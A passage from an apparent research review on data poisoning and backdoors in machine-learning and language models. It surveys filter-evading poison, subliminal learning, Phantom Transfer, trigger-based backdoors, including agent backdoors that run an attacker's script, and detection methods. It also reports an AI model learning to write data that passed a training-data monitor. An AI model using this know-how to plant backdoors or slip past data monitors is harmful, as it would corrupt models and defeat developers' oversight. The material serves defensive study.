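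A defender can stop the regress by collecting the reference independently, for example by photographing road signs with the company's own cameras. They trust the photographs because they know who took them. This takes staff time for every class the reference has to cover. The new photographs will also differ from the suspect ones in lighting, camera and location, and a detector may flag those differences as poison. SAGE avoids this mismatch by taking its examples from the suspect dataset, but those examples may be poisoned. Researchers can avoid this problem because they create the poison themselves. Draganov and colleagues, for instance, calibrated one filter on a clean version of the poisoned dataset, but a real defender who had such a version could train on it instead.

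Independence can also be an illusion. Two web crawls may contain the same poisoned Wikipedia article.

Another way to get a trusted set is to use data older than the threat. This takes little effort if somebody kept the files themselves and not just a list of web addresses. The defender also has to know when the threat began, which is difficult for an attack nobody has noticed yet. As with the year-old samples described earlier, an old reference would make clean records about recent products or events look suspicious.

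Human verification works best against wrong labels. If three people check each record independently and any one of them can reject it, and each misses 11% of the poison, together they would miss about 0.1%. They would also reject a quarter of the clean records, but this hardly matters when the defender needs only a few hundred. With clean-label poisoning, the same three people would miss 64%, and probably more, because they would tend to overlook the same pictures. Language-model judges cost less than people, but the one in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* had a similar weakness. Against such attacks, who made a record and when is better evidence than how the record looks.

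## Alterations that comparison does not reveal

Most checks on the content of records depend on the argument that poisoned records must look different from clean data to change the model much, so a defender who discards unusual records will discard the poison. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) lays out this argument and then tests it.

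Filters and detectors work only if the corrupted records differ from clean ones, the defender measures the property in which they differ, and the attacker hasn't adapted the records to that measurement. Any of these assumptions can fail. An exact comparison with a stored original needs none of them.

### Attacks adapted to a filter

Koh and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the defence. They trained linear classifiers, which decide by a weighted sum of a record's features, to detect spam in the Enron email collection and to tell positive from negative film reviews in the IMDB collection. The attacker could add poisoned records equal to 3% of the clean ones, so that about 2.9% of the combined data was corrupted. The defender then discarded a preset share of each class, starting with the most unusual records, and trained on the rest.

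They tested five filters, each with its own measure of what is unusual:

| Filter | A record is unusual if | How poisoned records pass |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from centre | it lies far from the average of its class | A little poison barely moves the average, so the attacker can work out the limit and stay inside it |
| Slab | it lies far from that average along the line joining the two class averages | As above |
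| Loss | a model trained on all the data fits it badly | Fitting a cluster of similar records lowers the total loss more than fitting a single one |
| Subspace | it doesn't follow the few patterns that describe most of the data | A cluster can become one of those patterns |
| Nearest neighbours | it lies far from its fifth-nearest neighbour | Records in a tight cluster are each other's neighbours |

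The attacker looks for the records that do the most damage among those the filter lets through:

$$\max_{D_p \subseteq F}\ L\big(\hat\theta,\, D_{\text{test}}\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta L\big(\theta,\, D_c \cup D_p\big)$$

Here *F* is the set of records that pass the filter, and *D*<sub>*c*</sub> and *D*<sub>*p*</sub> are the clean and the poisoned records. Every candidate set of poisoned records would require training a new model, so the researchers used three approximations.

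With 3% poisoned data, the spam filter's error rose from 3% to 24% and the film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%, despite the data filters. Older attacks, which were not designed to look normal, failed against the same data filters.

An attacker can design poisoned records that the model fits well but that still make it misclassify ordinary emails. Regularisation, a common precaution, limits how much any one record can influence the model, but it can backfire because it also makes the model less able to fit the small poisoned group separately from everything else.

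An attacker also loses little by clustering the poisoned records. For two common types of linear classifier, Koh and colleagues proved that copies of two records, one per class, can achieve anything a more varied set of poisoned records could, provided the filter's limits are fixed and have a simple (convex) shape. A search for near-duplicates might well catch these copies, but none of the five filters included one, and an attacker who expected such a search would presumably spread the records out a little.

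The experiment favoured the attacker, who knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Koh and colleagues found that the attacks remained strong when the attacker didn't know the test data. But they tested only linear classifiers, so the error rates don't apply to neural networks. A recent stress test suggests that the general problem does. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) let an AI model practise against a training-data monitor. With enough attempts, the model wrote data that passed the monitor and still made a small research model misaligned.

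### Subliminal learning

Some data contains almost nothing for a content filter to detect, even when no one has adapted it to evade the filter. In 2025, researchers reported that a language model can pass on a preference to another model through data with no apparent connection to the preference, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with several open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with an animal and had it continue rows of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student" copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. Afterwards, they asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was. In one test, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training.

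Any one of those rows could have come from an unbiased model. The difference is in how often particular digits follow others across thousands of rows, which a person or a language-model judge does not measure by reading the rows for meaning.

Earlier work traced the effect to the few positions where the biased teacher and the student would predict different digits. Leaving those positions out of training removed the effect. However, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* that this and similar remedies require the defender to know which trait to look for.

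Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, a common method that needs little compute because it leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when the addition was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The student that mentioned wolves half the time did so in only 12.9% of answers when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training.

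An attacker would need a developer who starts from the same model, uses LoRA with a suitable setting and keeps the same system prompt. Nief and colleagues call this channel unstable. It is much better evidence about the limits of filtering than about what attackers are likely to do.

### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, the attack mentioned earlier, a teacher model rewrote the answers in the 52,000-record Alpaca dataset while favouring a target. Draganov and colleagues used a list of keywords and a language-model judge to discard answers that gave the target away. The student doesn't have to be the same model as the teacher.

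They did this for four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom. They trained four student models from three developers (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2), then asked each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, president, historical leader or country. The attack success rate is the share of answers that named the target.

With Gemma-3 as the teacher, the average was 51%, ranging from 2% for Stalin in OLMo-2 to 92% for Reagan in Gemma-3. After training on clean answers, the average was below 1%. GPT-4.1 also worked as a teacher, except for Stalin, where its answers had almost no effect. The researchers suspect that GPT-4.1 wouldn't take on that role.

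The records contain some traces. In the dataset favouring the United Kingdom, a list of things people forget for a party includes "bin liners", a British term. Most answers contain less evidence. For example, the answer to a question about who wrote *Jane Eyre* is just the name Charlotte Bronte.

Draganov and colleagues tried to clean the Gemma-3 datasets in several ways. Some versions gave the defender far more information than a real one would have:

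| Defence | Poisoned records flagged | Average attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% at random | – | 56% |
| Word counts compared with ordinary Alpaca answers | 4.1–5.1% | 52% |
| Word counts compared with a clean counterpart | 4.3–5.4% | 53% |
| Language-model judge, not told about the attack | 0.1–1.2% | 53% |
| Language-model judge, told the target and the method | 1.4–5.8% | 48% |
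| Another model paraphrases every answer | – | 36% |

All of the records were poisoned, but no filter flagged more than 6% of them. Differences of a few points in the last column mean little, because removing records at random appeared to strengthen the attack.

The most telling failure is the comparison of word counts with a clean counterpart. The method divides each word's frequency in the suspect dataset by its frequency in the reference, and it flags every record containing a word whose ratio is too high. The researchers aimed for a threshold that would flag about 5% of clean data. The reference was the clean control set mentioned earlier, so conditions were close to ideal for this method. It still flagged only about as many records as it would in clean data, picking out things like code formatting.

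Paraphrasing reduced the attack's success by about a third. Some answers left little to rewrite, such as "Charlotte Bronte", which became "By Charlotte Bronte". Others lost words that might reveal the target, as when "bin liners" became "trash bags". The preference persisted, so it can't depend only on such words. Draganov and colleagues don't know which features of the text carry it.

They also tried four detectors that look for an unusual group of records, including spectral signatures, SPECTRE and activation clustering. GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target in 30% to 82% of its answers. That result is limited evidence against the detectors, because the dataset had no clean records for the poison to stand out from. A fairer test would mix the poisoned answers into a larger clean set. But the attack also weakens as the poisoned share falls, so that test would have to measure both detection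 and harm.

For another defence, the researchers used labelled examples of the poison to train a classifier that sorted records into five classes, one clean and one for each of the four targets. It was right about 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The poisoned records therefore differ from clean ones, but too slightly to identify reliably. Discarding every record not classified as clean stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets.

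### A corrected count of 1.6%

These results show how badly a corrected count can go wrong. The ordinary word-count filter flagged 5.1% of the dataset favouring the United Kingdom and 3.6% of a clean one. A defender who assumed that the filter catches every poisoned record would use the earlier correction formula with a true positive rate of 100%:

$$e = \frac{0.051 - 0.036}{1 - 0.036} \approx 1.6\%$$

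The true corrupted fraction is 100%. For the dataset favouring Catholicism, where the filter flagged 4.1%, the same calculation gives 0.5%.

The formula gives the correct share, 100%, when the defender enters the filter's actual true positive rate. That rate is 5.1%, because every record is poisoned and the filter flags 5.1% of them. A defender who doesn't know the rate can report 1.6% only as a minimum. Someone who took 1.6% as an estimate might delete the flagged 5.1% and train on the rest, all of which is poisoned.

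The judge that didn't know about the attack flagged 7.8% of the clean dataset but at most 1.2% of any poisoned one, so the formula gives a corrupted fraction of about −7%.

### Differences visible only in the whole dataset

A difference too small to see in any one record may still show up in an average. Suppose poisoning shifts some measurement of each answer by a twentieth of a standard deviation. Using that measurement to classify single answers as poisoned or clean would be right about 51% of the time. But the average of 50,000 answers has a standard error of only 0.0045 standard deviations, so the shift would be 11 times the standard error and obvious.

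Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, used this idea to identify the target. They turned every answer into an embedding and subtracted the embedding of a clean model's answer to the same prompt. Then they averaged the differences:

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\phi(a_i) - \phi(c_i)\big)$$

where *a* is an answer in the suspect dataset, *c* is the clean answer and φ is the embedding. Finally, they looked up which terms in a long list, taken from the public database Wikidata, had embeddings most similar to this average.

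With a clean version of the actual teacher, at least one of the 20 closest terms concerned the right target in 97% of cases, and a term matched a wrong target in 7%. The overall score was 0.83 with a correction for terms that are similar to almost every dataset, and 0.52 without it. On this scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

A real defender wouldn't know which model the attacker had used. When the clean answers came from two other models, the score fell to 0.46 because differences in the models' styles obscured the signal. The method then found the right target in 57% of cases.

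In another version of the test, which used a general vocabulary, the words closest to GPT-4.1's United Kingdom dataset included "telly", "bloke", "chap" and "Mum". The closest words usually indicate a broad subject but not the exact target, and they don't show whether the dataset is biased for or against it.

This is good evidence that Phantom Transfer leaves a measurable trace and that the earlier filters searched for it in the wrong place, but it does not yet provide a way to measure corruption. Every dataset in the test was fully poisoned towards a single target, so the 7% doesn't indicate how often a clean dataset would appear to have a target. Smaller poisoned shares would be much harder to detect. In the example above, poisoning 1% of the answers would shift the average by 0.0005 standard deviations, about a ninth of the standard error.

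### What filters and stored originals still catch

Filters remain useful against ordinary attacks. Draganov and colleagues tested the word counts and the judge on a published backdoor that inserts the trigger "BadMagick" into records. Both caught every poisoned record. The word counts flagged no clean records, while the judge flagged 6% of them, partly because some were objectionable even without the trigger.

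Versions of the defences built with knowledge of the attack also did well against less obvious poison. Both the judge and the word counts found every record in a dataset that gives a model the persona of Hitler. The judge also found every record in a dataset about Israeli dishes, which also has effects beyond its apparent subject, but the word counts found none. After the researchers gave it the key to a hidden code, the judge separated 1,035 answers that carried the code from 1,035 ordinary ones without a mistake.

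These checks are worth running even though Phantom Transfer gets past them, because they take little compute compared with training and force an attacker to use a more sophisticated method.

A stored original is even more reliable. If an attacker replaced 5,000 of Alpaca's answers, the defender could compare hashes to find every answer that differed from the original, however harmless it looked, and then restore the old ones.

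Comparison with the original does not reveal poison when the developer wanted new answers. Draganov and colleagues imagine a developer who wants a model to be concise. If a contractor delivers short answers to all the prompts, nearly every record will differ from the original, with or without poison. The developer then has to rely on knowing who produced the answers, with which model and under what instructions, or compare them with a second set from a trusted model, much as Jürß and Liò did.

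### Checks on the trained model

Poison that is hard to find in the data may be easier to detect in the model's behaviour. Draganov and colleagues asked their trained models open questions, such as what their favourite thing was, and had another model judge whether something seemed off. The judge flagged 100% of evaluations for models with a simple preference for Reagan, and 30% for a model trained on clean data. Without a clean model for comparison, a defender wouldn't know whether a rate of 30% was cause for concern.

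The same questions were considerably worse at distinguishing backdoored models from the clean one. These models favoured Catholicism only when the conversation mentioned Reagan, and a question about favourite things is unlikely to bring him up by chance. Petri, an automated tool that questions a model over many steps, barely distinguished either type of poisoned model from the clean one.

Other checks look at the parameters. Egan and colleagues developed STIFLE to find a subliminally transmitted trait without knowing what it is. The defender needs several datasets on different tasks, all written by the same suspect teacher:

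1. Train a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset, and record how the parameters changed.
2. Average the changes. The average contains the trait, but it consists mostly of useful skills.
3. Reduce the weight of directions in which the changes vary a lot between datasets.
4. Exaggerate the remaining direction in a model and see how its answers change.

In symbols, if Δ is the average change and *S* describes how the changes vary between datasets, the estimated direction is

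$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\,\bar\Delta}{\|S^{-1}\,\bar\Delta\|}$$

Suppose four datasets move a model by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 units towards a trait, and by 2, 2, 8 and 8 units towards better coding. The average change is 1 for the trait and 5 for coding, but the variances are 0.01 and 9. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and about 0.6 for coding, so the trait now has a much larger value than coding.

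The researchers tested STIFLE on animal preferences transmitted through seven new tasks. When they amplified the direction STIFLE found, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing that direction suppressed the preference and barely reduced performance on the tasks.

The method assumes that every dataset transmits the trait about equally strongly and that the trait isn't needed for the tasks. Egan and colleagues argue that an unevenly transmitted trait would be less dangerous because the student wouldn't show it reliably. That is reasonable for a general preference, but less so for a backdoor, which causes harm only in one narrow situation. STIFLE also returns a direction for a clean teacher, so someone still has to interpret the result. A developer who received only one dataset couldn't use the method.

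A defender may have only the finished model, for example after downloading it from the internet. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test what a defender can do in that case. The models have 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data for most of them and 1% or 5% for the rest. When the trigger appears, some models stop refusing harmful requests, some classify dangerous messages as safe, and others turn negative, either in general or about a particular person. The defender knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison.

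The simplest method was the most successful. The researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random words and word pieces, inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often they caused the bad behaviour. This ranking revealed the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. Three other, more elaborate methods, which use the model's parameters to construct a suspicious input step by step, never found the trigger. They instead produced jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

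The simple search had a large advantage because the researchers had put the trigger on the list. A defender would have to include it without knowing what it was. This is feasible if the trigger is a single common word, though the search would require 3.6 million answers per model and behaviour. Two-word triggers built from the same list would add 576 million candidates. Some of the backdoors respond to a subject or a style of writing, so no fixed string would match their triggers exactly.

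Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They did notice side effects that could serve as warnings. Some poisoned models scored very differently on a test of truthfulness, and some became easy to jailbreak in general. Neither effect proves poisoning, since careless fine-tuning could presumably cause it too.

None of these checks measures the corrupted fraction, because a model's behaviour doesn't show how many records caused it. A recovered trigger can help if the defender still has the training data, since they can count the records that contain it. This doesn't work for the simple version of Phantom Transfer, which has no trigger.

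## What a measured fraction says about harm

A corrupted fraction of 0.001% may still do harm. Experiments show that, in some settings, harm doesn't grow in proportion to the share of bad records, clean records don't dilute what a model learns from the bad ones, and some bad records do considerably more damage than others.

Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures for each target, only 0.00025% of LAION-400M. Attacks meant to make the model mislabel a chosen picture worked 60% of the time, and attacks meant to make a safety filter class a picture as indecent worked more than 90% of the time. Someone who knew only the fraction would probably have dismissed it. But each attack concerned a single picture, so these results don't show what 0.00025% would do to the model's general performance.

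### Count or share

Souly and colleagues used the gibberish backdoor to test whether the number of poisoned documents or their share matters. They trained 72 language models from scratch. The smallest normally trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set.

Researchers tested each model by adding the trigger to 300 prompts and measuring how much the perplexity of its output rose. Text is visibly garbled at a rise of 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 the backdoor failed at every size. If success depended on the poisoned share of the training data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

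Training the two smaller model sizes on half or double the usual amount of text also made little difference. Anthropic took part in the study, and the charts published with its summary show the backdoor appearing in a 600-million-parameter model after it had been trained on roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text was mixed in. In the two largest models, the backdoor began to appear after 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

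The result held in two more tests. In one, the researchers continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the success rate still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. In the other, they fine-tuned a chat model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

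*Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a model that screens requests for dangerous biological information. The attacker is an insider who labels some harmful requests as harmless and puts a secret phrase in front of them. About 32 such examples were enough to get nearly any harmful request with the phrase past the classifier. The number was the same for training sets of about 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 examples, so the sufficient share fell from 0.4% to 0.1% as the sets grew.

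The constant differs between attacks. The backdoor sometimes made the classifier easier to fool in other ways, which testers might notice. To prevent this, the insider can add correctly labelled harmful requests that contain a slightly wrong version of the phrase. The attack then needed 256 poisoned examples plus 256 of these near misses. On one of Anthropic's internal classifiers, also with near misses, 32 poisoned examples got 67 of 100 harmful requests through, and 128 got all of them through. The researchers trained only one model for each of those numbers.

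The experiments by Graf and colleagues on planted comments also fit a count better than a share, although the study doesn't make this comparison. They trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often each model preferred the favoured answer. They fixed the share of poisoned tokens and gave every model about 40 tokens of text per parameter, so the amount of poison can be calculated:

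| Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Model size | Share of tokens | Shift towards the favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |

Similar amounts of poison had similar effects even when the shares differed tenfold. But at the same share of 0.01%, the shift was 9.5 points in the smaller model and 17.6 in the larger. This evidence is only suggestive, because model size changes along with the share and the effect seems to level off at about 20 points.

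The effect of Phantom Transfer, an attack that hides a preference in harmless-looking answers, however, depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than their number. Draganov and colleagues mixed poisoned answers favouring Catholicism with clean ones. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers was as effective as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean answers, because both were 40% poisoned. The researchers tested this with one target and one student model, so it is much weaker evidence than the results from the 72 models, but it does show that a constant count is not a general rule.

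*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites two other cases in which the share mattered. When a quarter of the data in a subliminal learning experiment came from an unbiased teacher, the preference almost disappeared. An attack on the human ratings used to train chat models failed when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned.

A plausible explanation is that clean records weaken poison only if they bear on the same behaviour. Ordinary web pages don't contain the trigger, so another billion of them do little to teach a model what should follow it. Few of them compare Boeing with Airbus, either. By contrast, the clean answers in the Phantom Transfer test came from the same kind of prompts as the poisoned ones and presumably made the model's answers more neutral. The near misses in the classifier experiment closely resembled the trigger, and with them the attack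 needed eight times as many poisoned examples. None of these studies tested the explanation directly. If it is right, harm depends on the poisoned share of the relevant records, which can be large even when the poisoned share of the whole dataset is tiny.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can even create a backdoor. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The answers contained only numbers. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these examples and asked it ordinary questions. The copy never answered in German, whether or not the question mentioned Michael.

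Next they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. The new model answered in German to 72% of the questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. The attack, which had been useless when the poisoned share was 100%, was effective at 4.8%.

More training doesn't explain this. A model trained on only the 5,000 poisoned examples, for as many steps as the full mixture required, still didn't answer in German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned examples without clean data produced at most 4% German answers. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers was zero when all the examples were clean, peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and fell back to zero when all were poisoned.

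One proposed explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. Each contains a task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), so the model can link German to either. Training favours the smallest change that fits the data, and the task takes up far more of each example than the name does. The model therefore links German to number lists, and the name has no effect in ordinary conversation. If the data also includes clean examples, which show number lists without German, the name becomes the better explanation.

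Clarke and colleagues express this with a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. For an ordinary question that contains the trigger, the share of the German habit that the new model shows is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where *n<sub>p</sub>* and *n<sub>c</sub>* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data with exactly the same task. The constants *a* and *c* describe the penalty. It works like *a* extra examples of the task alone and *c* extra examples of the trigger alone, none of them showing the habit. Because the trigger is small, *c* is much larger than *a*. These are the results with the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and *q* at 1:

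| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Formula | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% | 72% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 81% | 59% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 3% | 0% |

The formula gives the right general shape but is only a rough approximation. With *q* at 1, it puts the peak near a poisoned share of 50% instead of 30%. It also can't explain why one model learned the habit from 100,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

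The formula correctly implies that an attacker needs some minimum number of poisoned examples. With 500 of them, *L* can't exceed 25%, however much clean data there is. In the experiment with 100,000 clean examples, the model began to learn the habit at about 500 poisoned ones. The formula also implies that unrelated clean data doesn't help the attacker. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German answers disappeared.

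The effect extends beyond hidden signals in numbers. Clarke and colleagues stamped a white patch on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. A small image classifier then classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7, although none of those digits had carried the patch in training. When the researchers added 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4, that share rose to 60.5%. Patched digits from 0 to 4 were almost always classified as 7 with or without the clean data, so the backdoor existed in both cases and the clean data made it apply more widely.

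The language experiments used small models and poison that the researchers had constructed, and nobody has yet shown the effect in pretraining. Even so, the effect makes it less reliable to test suspect records by training a model on them alone. A defender who saw no bad behaviour from that model might return the records to the training data, which would be the wrong decision in the German example.

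### Records with unequal effects

Even when the count and share are fixed, the harm depends on which records an attacker chooses. Draganov and colleagues sorted prompts by how open-ended they were. Training on a dataset of 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, made the model name Catholicism in more than half of its answers. With 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended prompts, the figure stayed below 20%. A longer, freer answer presumably gives the teacher model's preference more chances to affect the text.

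Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found an even larger difference. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then turned the models into agents that carry out tasks on the command line. The attacker wanted the agent to download and run a script whenever a trigger appeared. Some poisoned documents imitated conversations in which this happened, while others stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software change. The trigger was either a string of rare characters or a file path containing a particular company's name.

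The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts per prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt ran the attacker's command. These are the results for the largest model, with 4 billion parameters:

| Poisoned documents | Rare characters | Ordinary file path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated conversations | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| Rule stated in prose | 10.5% | 92.7% |

All four models had the same corrupted fraction. The most effective version was also the hardest to filter out, because it had no strange characters or recognisable conversation format. Allowing 32 attempts makes the rates look high, but an agent in regular use would encounter the trigger many times.

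Model size also mattered. The most effective version succeeded 13.1% of the time with 600 million parameters, 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion. Models of all three sizes trained on the same amount of text, so neither the number nor the share of poisoned tokens can explain the increase.

The records within a single harmful dataset also differ. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Such training can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too, which it did here in about 45% of test answers. The researchers then estimated how much each example contributed:

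$$\text{influence}(z) = -\nabla\phi(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(\theta, z)$$

Here φ measures how harmful the model's answers are, *L* is the loss on record *z*, and *H* describes how sharply the average loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. The minus sign and the terms after φ's gradient together approximate how the parameters would shift if the record counted slightly more in training. Multiplying that shift by the gradient of φ gives the resulting increase in harm.

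To check the estimates, the researchers removed different fifths of the dataset and trained again. Removing a random fifth changed little. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate of harmful answers to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Every record was bad advice, so in the last case fewer harmful records did more harm. A defender who deletes only part of the poison can't assume that the model has become safer.

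Training on just 5% of the examples, or about 300, produced harmful answers in 20% to 60% of cases, depending on which examples were chosen. Even a random 5% produced harmful answers slightly more often than the full dataset did.

A person or a classifier would have struggled to pick out the influential records. They tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but filtering for those traits worked less well than filtering by influence score. In a test with half good and half bad advice, a standard harmfulness classifier separated the two almost perfectly, yet filtering by influence changed the model at least as much as filtering with the classifier.

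Scores from one model also poorly predicted scores from another. For the advice on careers and education, two models' rankings were sometimes negatively correlated. A list of the most dangerous records is therefore reliable only for the model that produced it, and someone has to train that model on the bad data first.

### Training that comes afterwards

Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken poison from pretraining. In Graf and colleagues' largest model (1.3 billion parameters), a poisoned share of 0.1% shifted the preference by 19.0 points after pretraining but by 2.6 points after clean fine-tuning. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

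Fine-tuning also almost erased the differences in effect between the corrupted shares, even though the largest share was a hundred times the smallest. In the largest model, the remaining shift was 2.3 points at 0.001%, 3.3 points at 0.01% and 2.6 points at 0.1%.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite relation to model size, with their backdoor surviving best in the largest model. The backdoor was barely visible after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned to act as an agent, and emerged during clean fine-tuning. A defender who tested only the pretrained model would have missed it. The studies' results may differ because clean fine-tuning data rarely includes a backdoor's trigger, which leaves the backdoor more protected than a general preference between two companies, which has no trigger. This is a guess, since the two studies also measured different things.

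Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor survives realistic fine-tuning. With the German-switching backdoor, at least 1,700 more training steps on clean text slowly lowered the success rate. Every version started close to 100%, but how quickly the rate fell depended on how the researchers had spread the poison across the earlier steps.

Ordering the measured effects by corrupted fraction shows how little the fraction predicts:

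| Corrupted fraction | Amount | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00016% of tokens | 250 documents | Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | Reliable |
| 0.00025% of pictures | 1,000 pictures | Wrong label for one picture (Carlini and colleagues) | 60% |
| 0.0005% of tokens | 2,500 documents | Agent runs a script, rare characters (Hu and colleagues) | 1.4% |
| 0.001% of tokens | 520,000 tokens | Preference for a company (Graf and colleagues) | 11.2 points, then 2.3 after fine-tuning |
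| 0.1% of records | 32 records | Harmful requests pass a classifier (Bowers and colleagues) | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% of tokens | 100 million tokens | Agent runs a script, imitated conversations with rare characters (Hu and colleagues) | 0% |
| 30% of records | 9,000 records | German answers to Michael (Clarke and colleagues) | 58.7% |
| 100% of records | 30,000 records | German answers to Michael (Clarke and colleagues) | 0% |

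The success rates aren't directly comparable, because each study measured something different. The third row comes from a single training run, and the same attack did slightly worse at twenty times the share, so the 1.4% is uncertain. The run in the third row used about as many poisoned tokens as the gibberish attack in the first row, which suggests a complicated behaviour needs more poison than a simple one. Anthropic cautions that the constant count may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

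### The lethal dose conjecture

One theory does tie the tolerable amount of poison to the size of the dataset. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, considered a training set of *N* records and an input that the best possible learner needs at least *n* clean records to classify correctly. They conjecture that

$$\text{poisoned records any defence can tolerate} \ \le\ \Theta\!\left(\frac{N}{n}\right)$$

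where Θ means "up to a constant factor". If *N* is 50,000 and *n* is 500, no defence can withstand much more than about 100 poisoned records, counting both insertions and deletions. The tolerable share is then roughly 1/*n*, or 0.2%.

To see why, suppose two possible versions of the world require different answers, but their data differ in only one record out of 500. A learner needs about 500 clean records before it is likely to see any difference. An attacker can make the first version look exactly like the second by changing one record in 500, or 100 records in a dataset of 50,000. No algorithm can then determine which version is true. Tasks that take more clean data to learn can therefore be poisoned by corrupting a smaller share of the data.

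Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three simplified tasks. In one, a learner has to memorise the labels of *m* unrelated inputs. It needs on the order of *m* records, so it can tolerate about *N*/*m* poisoned records, which is the average number of clean records per input. Here too, the amount of poison the learner can tolerate depends only on the number of clean records on the same subject.

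The conjecture is compatible with the constant count of 250 documents. It describes the most poison that the best defence could withstand, and that limit can grow with the dataset. Souly and colleagues found no such growth, but they measured what succeeds against ordinary training with no defence, which can fail well below the limit. If a dataset grows twentyfold and *n* stays the same, the best defence could withstand twenty times as much poison, while 250 documents would still be enough to poison an undefended model.

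Levine and Feizi's partition defence comes within a constant factor of the limit if the conjecture is true. If the data is split into about *N*/*n* parts, each just large enough to train a decent classifier, an attacker has to corrupt a substantial share of the parts to change the classifiers' vote. Wang and colleagues improved the defence by varying the training pictures automatically, so that each classifier needed fewer of them. It could then withstand twice as many changes to CIFAR-10, and three times as many to a set of traffic signs, at about the same accuracy.

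If 250 poisoned documents each landed in a different part of a language model's training data, a developer would need more than 500 parts for the clean models to outvote the poisoned ones. Each model would be trained on less than 0.2% of the data and would perform far worse than a single model trained on all of it.

The conjecture also applies to one input at a time. An attacker who wants to lower a model's overall accuracy may need different poisoned records for different inputs. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) therefore argues that the conjecture could overestimate the effect of such attacks. This is consistent with the earlier MNIST experiment, in which a random forest lost less than a point of accuracy when 20% of the labels were wrong. A small corrupted fraction is more reassuring about a model's average performance than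 about its behaviour on an input chosen by an attacker.

### What to report besides the fraction

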